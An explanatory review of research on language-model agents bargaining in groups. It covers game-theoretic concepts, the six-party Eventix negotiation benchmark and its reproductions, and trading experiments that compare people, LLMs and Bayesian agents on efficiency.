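# How Language-Model Agents Bargain in Groups: Evidence on Cooperation, Competition and Communication

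## What does it mean for bargaining agents to cooperate or compete?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. It can make an offer, cast a vote or send a message to another agent. In research on multi-party bargaining, experimenters give several agents separate interests, have them negotiate together, and record whether they agree and on what terms. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many of the experimental designs come from decades of laboratory studies of human bargaining.

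Nearly all of these negotiations are mixed-motive games, in which the parties share some interests and conflict on others. For example, three towns that need a shared water plant all lose if their talks fail, but each would prefer that the other two pay for it. "Cooperate" and "compete" work as everyday descriptions of these motives but are too imprecise for measurement. An agreeable agent can leave everyone worse off, and agents that pursue only their own interests can reach a deal that helps all of them.

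### What an experiment consists of

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had a single model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives through separate calls. Each was instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. The proposer had a table of four plans with the points each group would receive. The representative who stood to lose under the proposer's favourite plan first made a public request, which was non-binding and could only name a plan. The proposer then put one plan to the vote, and a single "no" sent all three groups to the fallback. One of the games used the following table.

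| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| P2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting party asked for P1, the proposer offered P2, the requesting party voted no, and everyone got P3.

Other experiments vary the same few parts: a role for each agent, its payoffs, the rules for proposing and voting, and a channel for messages. Often each agent sees only its own payoffs. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller, where neither knows the other's reservation price (the most the buyer should pay or the least the seller should take). It also separates binding offers from talk. In free dialogue, a mention of "80" could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so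 agents in the paper's simulator make offers through structured commands that a program can log, and use ordinary sentences for the rest. Those sentences are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and do not directly change payoffs.

Human subjects in bargaining experiments earn money, but a model's payoff is a number in its instructions, and the model pursues it only to the extent that it follows those instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a two-party study of 2,160 negotiations across nine models, therefore presents its results as behaviour under one common set of prompts and does not claim to have measured the models' own bargaining bias.

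### Walk-away value, surplus and the Pareto frontier

A party's walk-away value, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), is what it receives if there is no deal, and so the least it should accept. In the game above, the walk-away values are 41, 42 and 42. The surplus is the parties' total gain beyond those values. P1 gives them gains of 10, 16 and 18, for a surplus of 44 points. P2 gives them 36, −9 and 29, for a surplus of 56. P2 has the largest total, but the requesting party has good reason to veto it because it would receive 9 points less than its walk-away value. An experimenter who scored these games by total points alone would count that veto as a failure.

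In a two-party trade, if the seller should take no less than 60 and the buyer should pay no more than 100, the surplus is 40 and any price in between suits both. If the seller needs at least 100 and the buyer has only 60, no price suits both and they should not trade. A high rate of agreement is therefore not good in itself. Bergemann and colleagues report that frontier models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when there is nothing to gain.

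The Pareto frontier consists of the deals that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. P3 lies inside it, since P1 and P4 are both better for all three groups. If the parties must pick one plan outright, P1, P2 and P4 all lie on the frontier, because switching between any two of them leaves at least one group with fewer points. Efficiency in this sense is a weak requirement, since P2 meets it even though it takes nine points from one group.

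### The Nash bargaining solution

The frontier does not determine which deal to expect. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the best-known answer for two parties. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he set conditions that any solution should meet. The parties never settle on a deal if another would be better for both. They gain equally in a symmetrical situation. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice. Since each party's utility scale also has no natural unit, the only solution that meets these conditions is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their walk-away values.

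Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and have walk-away values of 20 and 40, which leaves a surplus of 40. The product of their gains is largest when each gains 20, so they settle on 40 and 60, and either party would get more if its own walk-away value were higher.

Nash illustrates his solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and value them differently. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17 and a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, which would raise the total to 18 but lower the product to 56. The reason to prefer the product is that totals depend on arbitrary units. Tripling all of Jack's values changes nothing about what he wants, but the totals become 27 and 26, which reverses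 their order. Both products also triple, so their order stays the same.

With three parties, the rule multiplies their three gains. In the table, P1 scores 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880 and P4 scores 16 × 5 × 8 = 640, while P2 is excluded because it would leave one party worse off. The requesting party had asked for the plan the rule selects. But a proposer who controls the ballot does not have to offer that plan, and game theory has a different tool for analyzing the proposer's power.

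### Where cooperative and competitive outcomes come apart

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A competitive outcome results when each party maximises its own payoff without a binding agreement. A cooperative outcome achieves the joint gains available to the parties, and it is a cooperative equilibrium if no party can gain by deviating on its own. Whether a cooperative outcome is an equilibrium depends on the game, and two-party versions are enough to show how.

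In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium if the game is played once. Suppose two fishing fleets have promised to limit their catch, and no court enforces the promise. If both keep to the limit, each earns 3. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both overfish, each earns 1. A fleet earns more by overfishing whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to overfish, and each earns a third of what it would have earned had both kept to the limit. This can change if the game is repeated, overfishing is penalized, the promise becomes an enforceable contract, or the players care about more than their own earnings.

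The stag hunt has no such temptation. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Hunters may still choose hare because they doubt each other, since hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join in. If the stag takes three hunters, and the other two decide independently, a hunter must think each of them is more than about 87% likely to join in. A credible message could remove that doubt, which is one reason theorists expect talk to have more effect in some games than in others.

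Dividing a surplus is also difficult because many outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose two parties each demand a share of 100, and each receives its demand if the two demands total at most 100, and nothing otherwise. Any pair of demands that totals exactly 100, such as 50 and 50 or 90 and 10, is an equilibrium. All these pairs are efficient, so the parties can't choose among them by appealing to the common good, and their interests conflict over which one to choose. It is also an equilibrium for both parties to demand the full 100, because neither can gain by lowering its demand alone. The parties can therefore lose the whole surplus even though both want a deal.

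When agents fail to cooperate, the cause may be a temptation to defect, doubt about what the others will do, or a dispute over shares. These problems have different remedies, and real negotiations mix all three. Bargaining experiments use Nash equilibrium as a benchmark, not as a forecast of what players will do. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved a broad impossibility result about how players could adjust their behaviour to reach Nash equilibria, and they call Nash equilibrium a fundamentally incomplete description of long-run behaviour.

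### What a third party adds

A deal between two parties needs the consent of both, but with three parties, the voting rule determines whether a deal can pass without everyone's consent. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, describe the possible rules by one number, k, which is how many yes votes a proposal needs, including the proposer's own. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100, and all get nothing if no proposal passes. At k = 3, the rule is unanimity and each party has a veto. At k = 2, it is majority rule, and at k = 1, the proposer decides alone.

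When three parties divide 100 by majority rule, any two can take everything, so for every division there is another that two of them prefer. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B, now left with nothing, can then offer C an even split.

Game theorists express this with the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by going its own way. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, give the standard definition: each coalition has a worth, the amount it can secure by itself, and a division of the whole lies in the core if the members of every coalition together receive at least that worth. Under majority rule each pair is worth 100, so a core division would have to satisfy

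A + B ≥ 100, A + C ≥ 100, B + C ≥ 100.

Adding the three lines counts each party twice and gives 2(A + B + C) ≥ 300. The parties would need 150 between them but have only 100, so the core is empty. Under unanimity, a pair can secure nothing on its own, so every division of the 100 with no negative shares is in the core. The core therefore doesn't single out a division in either case. Whether agents' coalitions hold in practice has to be tested.

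With the plans in Ali's table, the voting rule can determine whether a selfish proposer harms another group. Suppose every representative votes for any plan that beats its fallback. Under majority rule, the proposer can offer P2, which harms one group but wins the third party's vote and gives the proposer 77. Under unanimity, P2 fails, and the best plan for the proposer that would pass is P4, which gives it 57 and benefits all three groups.

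Ali compared majority rule with unanimity in an earlier set of games, in which GPT-4.1 played all the roles and each conflict menu held eight plans, only one of them good for everybody. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at some group's expense. Under unanimity, two passed, and both benefited everybody. Unanimity protected the minority but often led to deadlock. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives a small example of what majority rule allows over time. In a simulated society of three agents that elected a tax planner by majority every year, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than they were.

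### The Baron–Ferejohn model

Committees reach decisions under majority rule even when the core is empty. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, obtained a definite prediction by specifying who may propose and when. In the basic version, a lottery picks one of the three members to propose a division of the pot. If two members vote yes, the game ends. Otherwise, the process repeats with a new lottery, but each round of delay multiplies everyone's payoff by a discount factor d, so d = 0.9 means a loss of a tenth per round.

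The members have equal chances in the lottery, so before it each expects a third of the pot on average. A member who rejects an offer waits a round for that third, which makes it worth d/3 today, so a self-interested member will accept d/3 or more. The proposer needs only one vote besides its own, so in equilibrium it offers d/3 to one partner, gives the other member nothing, and keeps 1 − d/3. That is two-thirds of the pot when members do not discount delay (d = 1), and five-sixths at d = 0.5, because impatient members accept less. Under unanimity the proposer must pay both of the others and keeps 1 − 2d/3, which is one third at d = 1. Agranov (2020), in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, gives the general formula for the proposer's share as 1 − (q − 1)d/n, for a committee of n members and q required votes.

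This solution is unique only if strategies are stationary, meaning that nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. Without that restriction, patient players can sustain almost any division, for instance by punishing whoever departs from it. The restriction may not hold for language models, because their prompts often include the whole transcript.

A fixed order of proposers can produce still harsher results. Agranov, Nageeb Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, work through a case with three rounds and no discounting, in which Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. In an illustrative version, the three divide 100, and their walk-away values are 10 for Alice, 20 for Bob and 60 for Carol. In round three, Carol would offer Alice 10 for her vote, since Alice would accept less than Bob, and keep 90.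 Foreseeing this, Bob would also offer Alice 10 in round two, leaving Carol with nothing. Carol would therefore gain nothing by rejecting Alice's proposal in round one, so Alice can keep the entire 100 with Carol's consent. Carol gets nothing despite having by far the best walk-away value, because under majority rule a walk-away value protects its owner only if the talks actually reach the point of breakdown. Under unanimity, she could have insisted on her 60.

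### How people play it

Human proposers take much less than the equilibrium share. Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected the majority-rule experiments on this model through 2018 and pooled those in which the players were on equal terms. In groups of three with d = 1, proposers with some experience of the game asked for an average of 52% of the pot, against a predicted 67%. At d = 0.5, they asked for 50%, against a predicted 83%. The cost of delay, which changes the predicted share, did not significantly affect what proposers asked for.

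Other parts of the prediction hold up better. In the pooled data, 62% of proposals gave a share to just enough members to pass, and 85% of proposals passed in the first round. Proposers do leave people out, but they are far less willing to give a small share to the partner they include. Baranski and Morton also found strong evidence that players who had disliked an offer retaliated against the failed proposer, which stationary strategies exclude. The theory does poorly at predicting whom proposers include. *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining* (Diermeier and Morton, 2005) found that, in three-player games with a limited number of rounds, the theory predicted the proposer's chosen partner hardly better than a coin flip.

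Fair-mindedness is at best a partial explanation for the even splits. Agranov and colleagues varied the length of the game from one round to three. Among students at Caltech, 86% of one-round offers left one member out, and proposers kept an average of 77% in those offers. In three-round games where one partner was weak in theory, proposers who approached that partner kept just over 50%, and 62% of these offers were equal splits between the two. Yet in the one-round games, where proposers could see who was weak, similar people had been quite willing to exploit a weak partner. Voters also began to weigh fairness in the longer games, which made an even offer close to the most profitable one. An even offer alone doesn't show whether an agent values equality, expects a greedier offer to fail, or is repeating a habit from the human writing it was trained on.

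Communication makes people's divisions less equal under majority rule and more equal under unanimity. Under majority rule with d = 1, proposers in groups of three get 61% with free-form messages and 52% without them. Agranov's survey attributes this to the fact that members left out of a deal get nothing, so they compete for a place in it by offering in private messages to accept smaller shares. Under unanimity, people talk mostly in public and about fairness.

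### Disposition, outcome and theory

"Cooperative" has three senses in this literature, which are easily confused. In game theory, it names a branch of the field. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) distinguished his own theory, in which each participant acts independently, from the earlier theory of coalitions. Today, cooperative game theory assumes that parties can make binding agreements and studies which ones they would make; the core is one of its concepts. Non-cooperative theory derives outcomes from individual moves, and it includes the Baron–Ferejohn model even though that model's players form a coalition. The label does not describe how well the players treat each other. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash set out two ways to solve the cooperative problem, one using axioms and the other using a non-cooperative model of the negotiation.

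The other two senses are a disposition, meaning a readiness to concede, share or trust, and an outcome, meaning that the parties achieve the joint gains available to them. A cooperative disposition does not guarantee a cooperative outcome. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 two-party negotiations among five frontier models and found that the most accommodating buying style, which conceded quickly, was associated with both the lowest share of the surplus and the lowest rate of deals. The model with the largest share and the most agreements opened far from its limit and then conceded step by step.

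Disposition and outcome can also differ in the opposite case, when a selfish agent fails to reach a deal that is in its own interest. In 60 games of the kind tabulated above, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same plans, request and reminder that the offer needed three votes, but showed only one copy how many groups would gain under each plan. Without that count, 6 of the 60 games ended in a mutual gain; with it, 31 did. A proposer choosing at random would have proposed a mutual gain about half the time. Both copies were told to serve their own group, so selfishness alone cannot explain the 54 failures without the count, each of which left the proposer with less than it would have received from either compromise. The experiment does not show whether the count helped the model foresee the votes or simply marked an option to pick, and it covers one model in one type of game.

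## Can groups of language models reach an agreement?

Groups of language-model agents often reach agreements, but a high agreement rate can be a poor measure of how well they negotiate. The clearest example is a six-party game that three research teams have run. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted it from an exercise for teaching people to negotiate. In this scoreable game, each party privately assigns points to every option on every issue, and a deal's value to a party is the sum of that party's points for the options in it.

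### The six-party game

In one version of a negotiation game by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a company called Eventix wants to build a sports complex on the coast of Aberdeen. It negotiates with the Ministry of Culture and Sport, the governor, the local workers' union, the neighbouring cities and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. They negotiate over five issues: the government grant (four options), the location of the buildings (three), the environmental impact (three), compensation for the neighbouring cities (five) and hiring preference for union members (four). These options combine into 720 possible deals.

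Every agent receives the same public description and its own confidential score sheet, which runs up to 100 points and sets the minimum score the agent may accept. The agent also gets this minimum, its walk-away value, if the talks fail. Agents may mention their priorities but not their scores.

Eventix opens by proposing its preferred deal. The agents then take 24 turns, four each, in random order, and every message is public. On its turn, an agent reads the last six messages, reasons in a private scratchpad, and either supports an earlier deal or proposes another. Eventix then makes a final proposal, which succeeds if it meets the minimum requirements of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which each have a veto. In the main variant, the compromising game, the prompts instruct every agent to prefer any deal above its minimum to no deal and to be very open to compromise.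 Other variants include greedy or hostile agents.

Suppose the final proposal combines a £1.5 billion grant, a mix of onshore and offshore buildings, special precautions for seals and whales, £200 million in compensation, and one union member hired for every non-member. Eventix would score 29 + 8 + 7 + 10 + 10 = 64 points from this deal, 9 above its minimum. The table shows all six parties' scores for this deal, for Eventix's opening proposal, and for the same deal with the buildings moved onshore.

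| Party | Minimum | Eventix's opening | Compromise | Compromise, onshore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix (veto) | 55 | 100 | 64 | 56 |
| Ministry (veto) | 65 | 19 | 76 | 70 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 0 | 48 | 54 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 0 | 47 | 70 |
| Governor | 30 | 76 | 62 | 54 |
| Workers' union | 50 | 45 | 71 | 51 |

Only Eventix and the governor would accept the opening proposal. The compromise would pass with the support of five parties, but it would leave the Green Alliance 3 points worse off than no deal. Everyone would accept moving the buildings onshore. Eventix would lose 8 points from the move, but under its instructions it gets a 10-point bonus if the vote is unanimous, so it would end up 2 points ahead.

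Of the 720 deals, 55 pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties. A deal picked at random would pass about 8% of the time.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The first results are dated because they come from models from 2023 and early 2024. With its best prompt, GPT-4 reached a five-party agreement in 81% of games and a six-party agreement in 33%. Eventix proposed a passing deal at some point in every game, but ended on a failing one in about a fifth of them.

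To learn which skills mattered, Abdelnabi and colleagues added and removed steps in the private reasoning that the prompt asked for. An agent might first calculate what earlier proposals were worth to it, then infer what the others wanted, draw up three candidate deals, choose one, and plan its next turn. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that left out the calculation and the candidate deals. When the researchers also removed the step of inferring what others wanted, five-party agreement fell from 81% to 60% and six-party agreement from 33% to 15%. They tested the effect of planning only on a weaker prompt, where removing it lowered five-party agreement from 45% to 28%. Eventix's proposals also stopped improving for the group.

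Adding reasoning steps did not always help. GPT-4 succeeded in 15% of games with all the steps and 25% with none. When it had to list candidate deals, it tended to pick the one that scored highest for itself.

GPT-3.5 reached five-party agreement in at most 20% of games. Many of its failures were basic errors rather than poor strategy. About a fifth of its proposals fell below the proposer's own minimum, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4. Its agents misread their score sheets, made addition errors, and revealed confidential scores in a quarter of their public answers. One agent concluded that the workers' union wanted no union preference in hiring, an option worth nothing to the union. When GPT-3.5 played Eventix, the proposing party, and GPT-4 played the other five, the success rate fell to 50%, so one weak agent in that role harmed every party.

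Adding parties also made it much harder to satisfy everyone. GPT-4 did so in 90% of games with three parties, 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with six. Raising the minimum scores until only 17 deals could pass lowered five-party agreement to 30%.

### Later models and changing rankings

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam re-ran the game with corrected code. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, mostly with freely downloadable weights, in ten games each. GPT-4o mini did best at 80%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 70% and Qwen 2.5 32B at 60%. Most of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did poorly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave no readable deal in 60% of its games because it did not follow the required format, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to complete one game because it began producing irrelevant text.

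Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran 14 models for 20 games each. GPT-4o reached five-party agreement in 75% of games and six-party agreement in 10%. Two models that DeepSeek had trained on the worked reasoning of its larger R1 model did much better, as one reached 95% and 55% and the other 90% and 65%. The second started from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 60% and 0% by itself. This comparison suggests that training on long step-by-step reasoning helps a model find a deal for everyone, though it rests on one pair of models. The scores also mean that the base game was close to solved for models released in January 2025, at least by the five-party standard.

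The models' rankings differed between games. Abdelnabi and colleagues had created a reworded version of the base game and three new games with their own stories and scores, but reported only GPT-4's results on these. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three more models on all five games. The table gives the percentage of five-party agreements, with six-party agreements in parentheses.

| Game | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
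|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 (33) | 55 (5) | 80 (0) | 85 (0) |
| Base, reworded | 86 (24) | 55 (0) | 60 (15) | 95 (5) |
| New game 1 | 65 (10) | 35 (5) | 25 (5) | 80 (30) |
| New game 2 | 70 (40) | 15 (15) | 40 (40) | 30 (15) |
| New game 3 | 86 (81) | 55 (55) | 0 (0) | 80 (80) |

Mistral-Small nearly ties with Qwen in the base game and beats it in the second new game, but fails every time in the third, where Qwen succeeds in 80% of games. With 20 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so small gaps in the table could easily be due to chance, but chance cannot explain a gap of 80 points. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not support an objective comparison of models' negotiating skill, and the table supports their conclusion. The games are also less varied than they look, since all five concern construction projects, as did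 all ten new ones that the team generated with the original prompt.

Results also depend on the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four reasoning steps. Qwen2.5-72B scored between 80% and 95%, while GPT-4o mini ranged from 5% to 65% and did best with none of the steps. García and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-4o mini, which scored 30% with no steps and at least 70% with every prompt that included any. With the prompt that had suited GPT-4, GPT-4o mini scored 80% in one reproduction and 55% in the other. Both teams had to reconstruct the prompts from the original ablation without the exact text, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

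Errors in the original code also affected scores. If Eventix's final answer contained no valid deal, the program used the last valid deal it had proposed, which inflated the success rate. The evaluation script also lowered Eventix's minimum by 10 points whether or not the deal was unanimous.

Leaks of confidential information were also largely a software fault. The program used markers in the text to separate an agent's scratchpad from its public answer, and when a model left them out, the other agents could read its private reasoning. García and colleagues found such formatting failures in 39% to 67% of the answers of the four smallest models they could score, and none in the answers of the strongest. After Carrasco Pollo and colleagues rewrote the code that separates the two, measured leakage fell from 69% to zero for Llama 3 8B and to below 0.4% for all six leak-prone models. Carrasco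 Pollo and colleagues attribute a drop in agreement to the loss of this accidental information, but the pattern is mixed, since five-party agreement fell for four of the six models and rose for two. Leakage rates from the original code are therefore poor evidence that a model gives away secrets when it bargains.

### One agent with nobody to talk to

García and colleagues then gave the sponsor's role to a single agent, with no other agents to talk to. It received the usual public description and its own score sheet, started from the sponsor's opening proposal, and named a final deal either immediately or after six rounds of revising its own ideas. With the prompt that had suited GPT-4, GPT-4o mini found a deal acceptable to five parties in 90% of games when it answered immediately and in 80% after six rounds. Its success rate in a full group had also been 80%. Qwen 2.5 32B gave the same answer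 every time when it worked alone, and that deal was also acceptable, whereas it had succeeded in 60% of games in the group.

This is possible because a reader can guess most of the parties' wishes from their names and complaints in the public description. For example, the environmental group fears for local wildlife, and the other cities want compensation. Before the parties talked, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' preferences among the options. Choosing middle options also works well. The compromise in the first table takes a middle option on every issue. Two issues have four options, and therefore two middle ones, so there are four such deals. Three pass, and the fourth fails because it gives Eventix only 50 points. Eventix can see this from its own score sheet, so a sponsor that chose middle options and checked its own score would always succeed.

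The five agents other than the sponsor have little power. The prompts mention a vote, but no agent casts one. A program compares the final proposal with each party's minimum, so these five can affect the result only by persuading the sponsor to propose something else.

García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not measure cooperation, communication or negotiation. This is mostly right for five-party agreement in the base game. If one agent can find an acceptable deal alone, a group's 80% success rate is not evidence that its members exchanged anything useful. But GPT-4o mini is an exception in their data. When the prompt contained every reasoning step, it succeeded in 70% of group games and only 30% of solo ones, while Qwen succeeded in every game of both kinds. The baseline covers only two models and ten games per setting, but conversation may help a model that reasons badly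 alone under a given prompt. Testing this requires running the same model with the same prompt both alone and in a group.

Agreement among all six parties is harder to reach, and there is little evidence on whether talking helps. With GPT-4's prompt, Qwen satisfied all six parties in three of ten group games but never alone. With the fuller prompt, Qwen did so in one group game and never alone, while GPT-4o mini did so once alone and never in the group.

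A different baseline suggests that reaching unanimity may require the parties' private information but not conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a simple program in which each party in turn improves the deal for itself until it meets its own minimum, then passes it on. They reported 37% five-party agreement and 28% six-party, or unanimous, agreement. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce those figures because the original rule did not define which issue a party should change first. They had each party take the issues in random order and got 63% and 47%. The program therefore reached fewer five-party agreements than GPT-4 did in conversation, but more unanimous ones. The gap in unanimity was wider in the first new game, at 70% for the program and 10% for GPT-4. The program's parties exchange no arguments, but each change a party makes to the deal reveals something about its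 private score sheet.

### Whether the agreements are good ones

Counting agreements treats all acceptable deals as equally good. García and colleagues tested this assumption and found that 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the base game lie on the Pareto frontier. They infer that the agents are searching for any acceptable deal and that the game becomes almost zero-sum once they find one. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted only 55 acceptable deals in the same game. The published score sheets give 55 without Eventix's unanimity bonus and 77 with it, because the bonus lifts Eventix over its minimum in 22 deals that the other five parties accept.

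The second inference goes too far. Deals on the frontier can have different totals, and the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across the acceptable deals. In the third new game, only 34 of the 89 acceptable deals are on the frontier, so agents could often reach agreement and still miss a deal that was better for some parties and worse for none. The frontier is also an easy test to pass in this setting, since 705 of the 720 deals would be on it if the parties received their scores for every deal, including those that now fail.

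García and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all parties have the same score and approaches 1 when one party has everything. Under GPT-4's prompt, the final deals in the compromising game had coefficients between 0.11 and 0.13, whether or not the agents had talked, which is slightly more equal than the average acceptable deal, at 0.14. The coefficient uses each party's whole score, not its gain over its walk-away value, so the compromise worked out above looks fairly even, at 0.10, although the governor gains 32 points from it and the Green Alliance loses 3.

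Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tracked the total score, the lowest score and the product of all scores throughout the negotiation. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, the total fell as the talks went on and varied widely between games. With a high-performing model, it rose slowly and steadily. The lowest score and the product followed much the same pattern, so the researchers found no sign that the stronger agents were raising the group's total at one party's expense.

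### When the agents really vote

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) removes some of these weaknesses with a game that keeps the private score sheets but lets the agents cast real votes. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. They take turns proposing a complete deal, so no single party controls the final offer. The others vote on each proposal at once, and the first proposal with four supporters, including its proposer, becomes the agreement.

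Baseline agreement rates for recent models in this game varied widely. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 95.5% of games, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 94.5%, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 47% and Grok-4.1-Fast in 41.5%. Comparing these rates with those from the six-party game would not measure progress, because the rules differ and the study examines how agents deal with a covert saboteur.

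With reasoning switched off, agreement rose to 99.5% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 66.5% for Grok, but parties also accepted deals below their own walk-away values more often. The rise in agreement is therefore not a clear improvement in bargaining. In the six-party game, a program applied each party's minimum automatically, so none of the five could accept such a deal when the final proposal came.

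## How much of the possible gain do agents capture, and who gets it?

Efficiency is the surplus the parties realise from their agreements, divided by the largest surplus they could have realised. It does not measure how they split that surplus.

### A small trade among three agents

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each hold ten green chips and four red ones. A green chip is worth 50 cents to all three, so it serves as money. A red chip is worth 20 cents to Ann, 50 cents to Ben and 90 cents to Cara. The group gains most if Cara ends up with every red chip. Moving Ann's four to her creates 4 × $0.70 = $2.80, and moving Ben's four creates 4 × $0.40 = $1.60, so the largest possible surplus is $4.40. The table shows four ways the trading could go.

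| Trades | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Cara's gain | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sells Cara 4 red for 2 green | $0.20 | $0 | $2.60 | $2.80 | 64% |
| Ann sells Cara 4 red for 7 green | $2.70 | $0 | $0.10 | $2.80 | 64% |
| Ann sells Cara 4 red for 2 green, and Ben sells Cara 4 red for 5 green | $0.20 | $0.50 | $3.70 | $4.40 | 100% |
| Ann and Ben each sell Cara 4 red for 5 green | $1.70 | $0.50 | $2.20 | $4.40 | 100% |

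The first two outcomes differ only in price. At the higher price, Ann gains exactly what Cara loses, so the total stays at $2.80. The missing 36% of the possible gain was lost because Ben's chips were never sold. Efficiency also falls when chips go to the wrong buyer. If Ann had sold her four chips to Ben and trading had stopped there, the group would have gained only $1.20, or 27% of what was possible.

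A party can have good reason to prefer a less efficient outcome. Ann gets $2.70 in the second row, more than she gets in either efficient row.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built programs in a larger game of this kind. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, and there are two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other colour, every player has a private value per chip, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players can see one another's chips and all past offers. They take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each player makes three proposals. The other two players answer at the same time, and if both accept, a random draw decides which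 of them trades.

In this game, the player who most wants red chips may run out of chips to pay with, so adding up differences in value, as in the example above, can overstate what is possible. Qian and colleagues compute the best outcome by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total under constraints. The quantity to maximise is

total value = sum, over all players and colours, of (value of one chip to the player) × (number of those chips the player ends with).

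A reallocation of chips must keep the total number of each colour the same, leave nobody with fewer than zero of any colour, and leave nobody with a collection worth less to them than the one they started with. The highest total value to their holders that the chips can reach under these constraints, minus the total value of the starting chips, is the largest possible surplus, or Pareto bound.

Even skilful players should usually fall short of this bound, because each knows only its own values, while the linear program uses everyone's. For example, Ann might refuse any price below 80 cents a chip and Cara any price above 60 cents, each hoping the other will give way. A trade worth $2.80 would then fail. Qian and colleagues cite a theorem showing that no bargaining procedure can guarantee both full efficiency and honest play when values are private.

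The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States and paid each of them $4 plus their surplus from one of the two games they played. The participants played in groups of three, producing 144 games and 1,296 proposals. The researchers then set up groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents with the same chips and values. Some agents worked from a simple prompt based on the instructions given to the human players. Others generated several candidate proposals, then called the model again to choose among them.

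The purpose-built programs were Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each set of chip values the other players might have and update these probabilities during the game. A Bayesian agent proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, calculated as its own gain from the trade multiplied by the probability that somebody will accept. It assumes that other players accept any trade that immediately benefits them, so if a player refuses to give up one red chip for one green, for example, it rules out red values below 50 cents for that player.

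In the three-colour game, language models reached up to 62% of the Pareto bound and people reached 59%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%, depending on the number of colours.

GPT-4o and the human players produced similar total surpluses in different ways. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left the other side a substantial gain, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted them. People proposed fairer-looking trades, but other people rejected them more often. The Bayesian agents made highly self-interested proposals that were often rejected, yet they produced the largest surplus for the group.

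Generosity alone cannot explain why GPT-4o fell short of the Bayesian agents, because the group's total surplus depends only on who holds which chips at the end, not on the price of each trade. The GPT-4o groups must have moved too few chips or moved them to the wrong players. Rejections may also have helped the Bayesian agents. A rejected offer uses up a turn, but a Bayesian agent can learn from it about the other players' values and use that to find a better trade later. The experiment does not isolate this effect.

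Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player in the same group. In a group of GPT-4o agents, each one gives away surplus when it proposes and receives surplus when others propose, so the concessions roughly cancel out. They might not cancel out against a harder bargainer, and an agent with the same habits could then get a small share of the same total.

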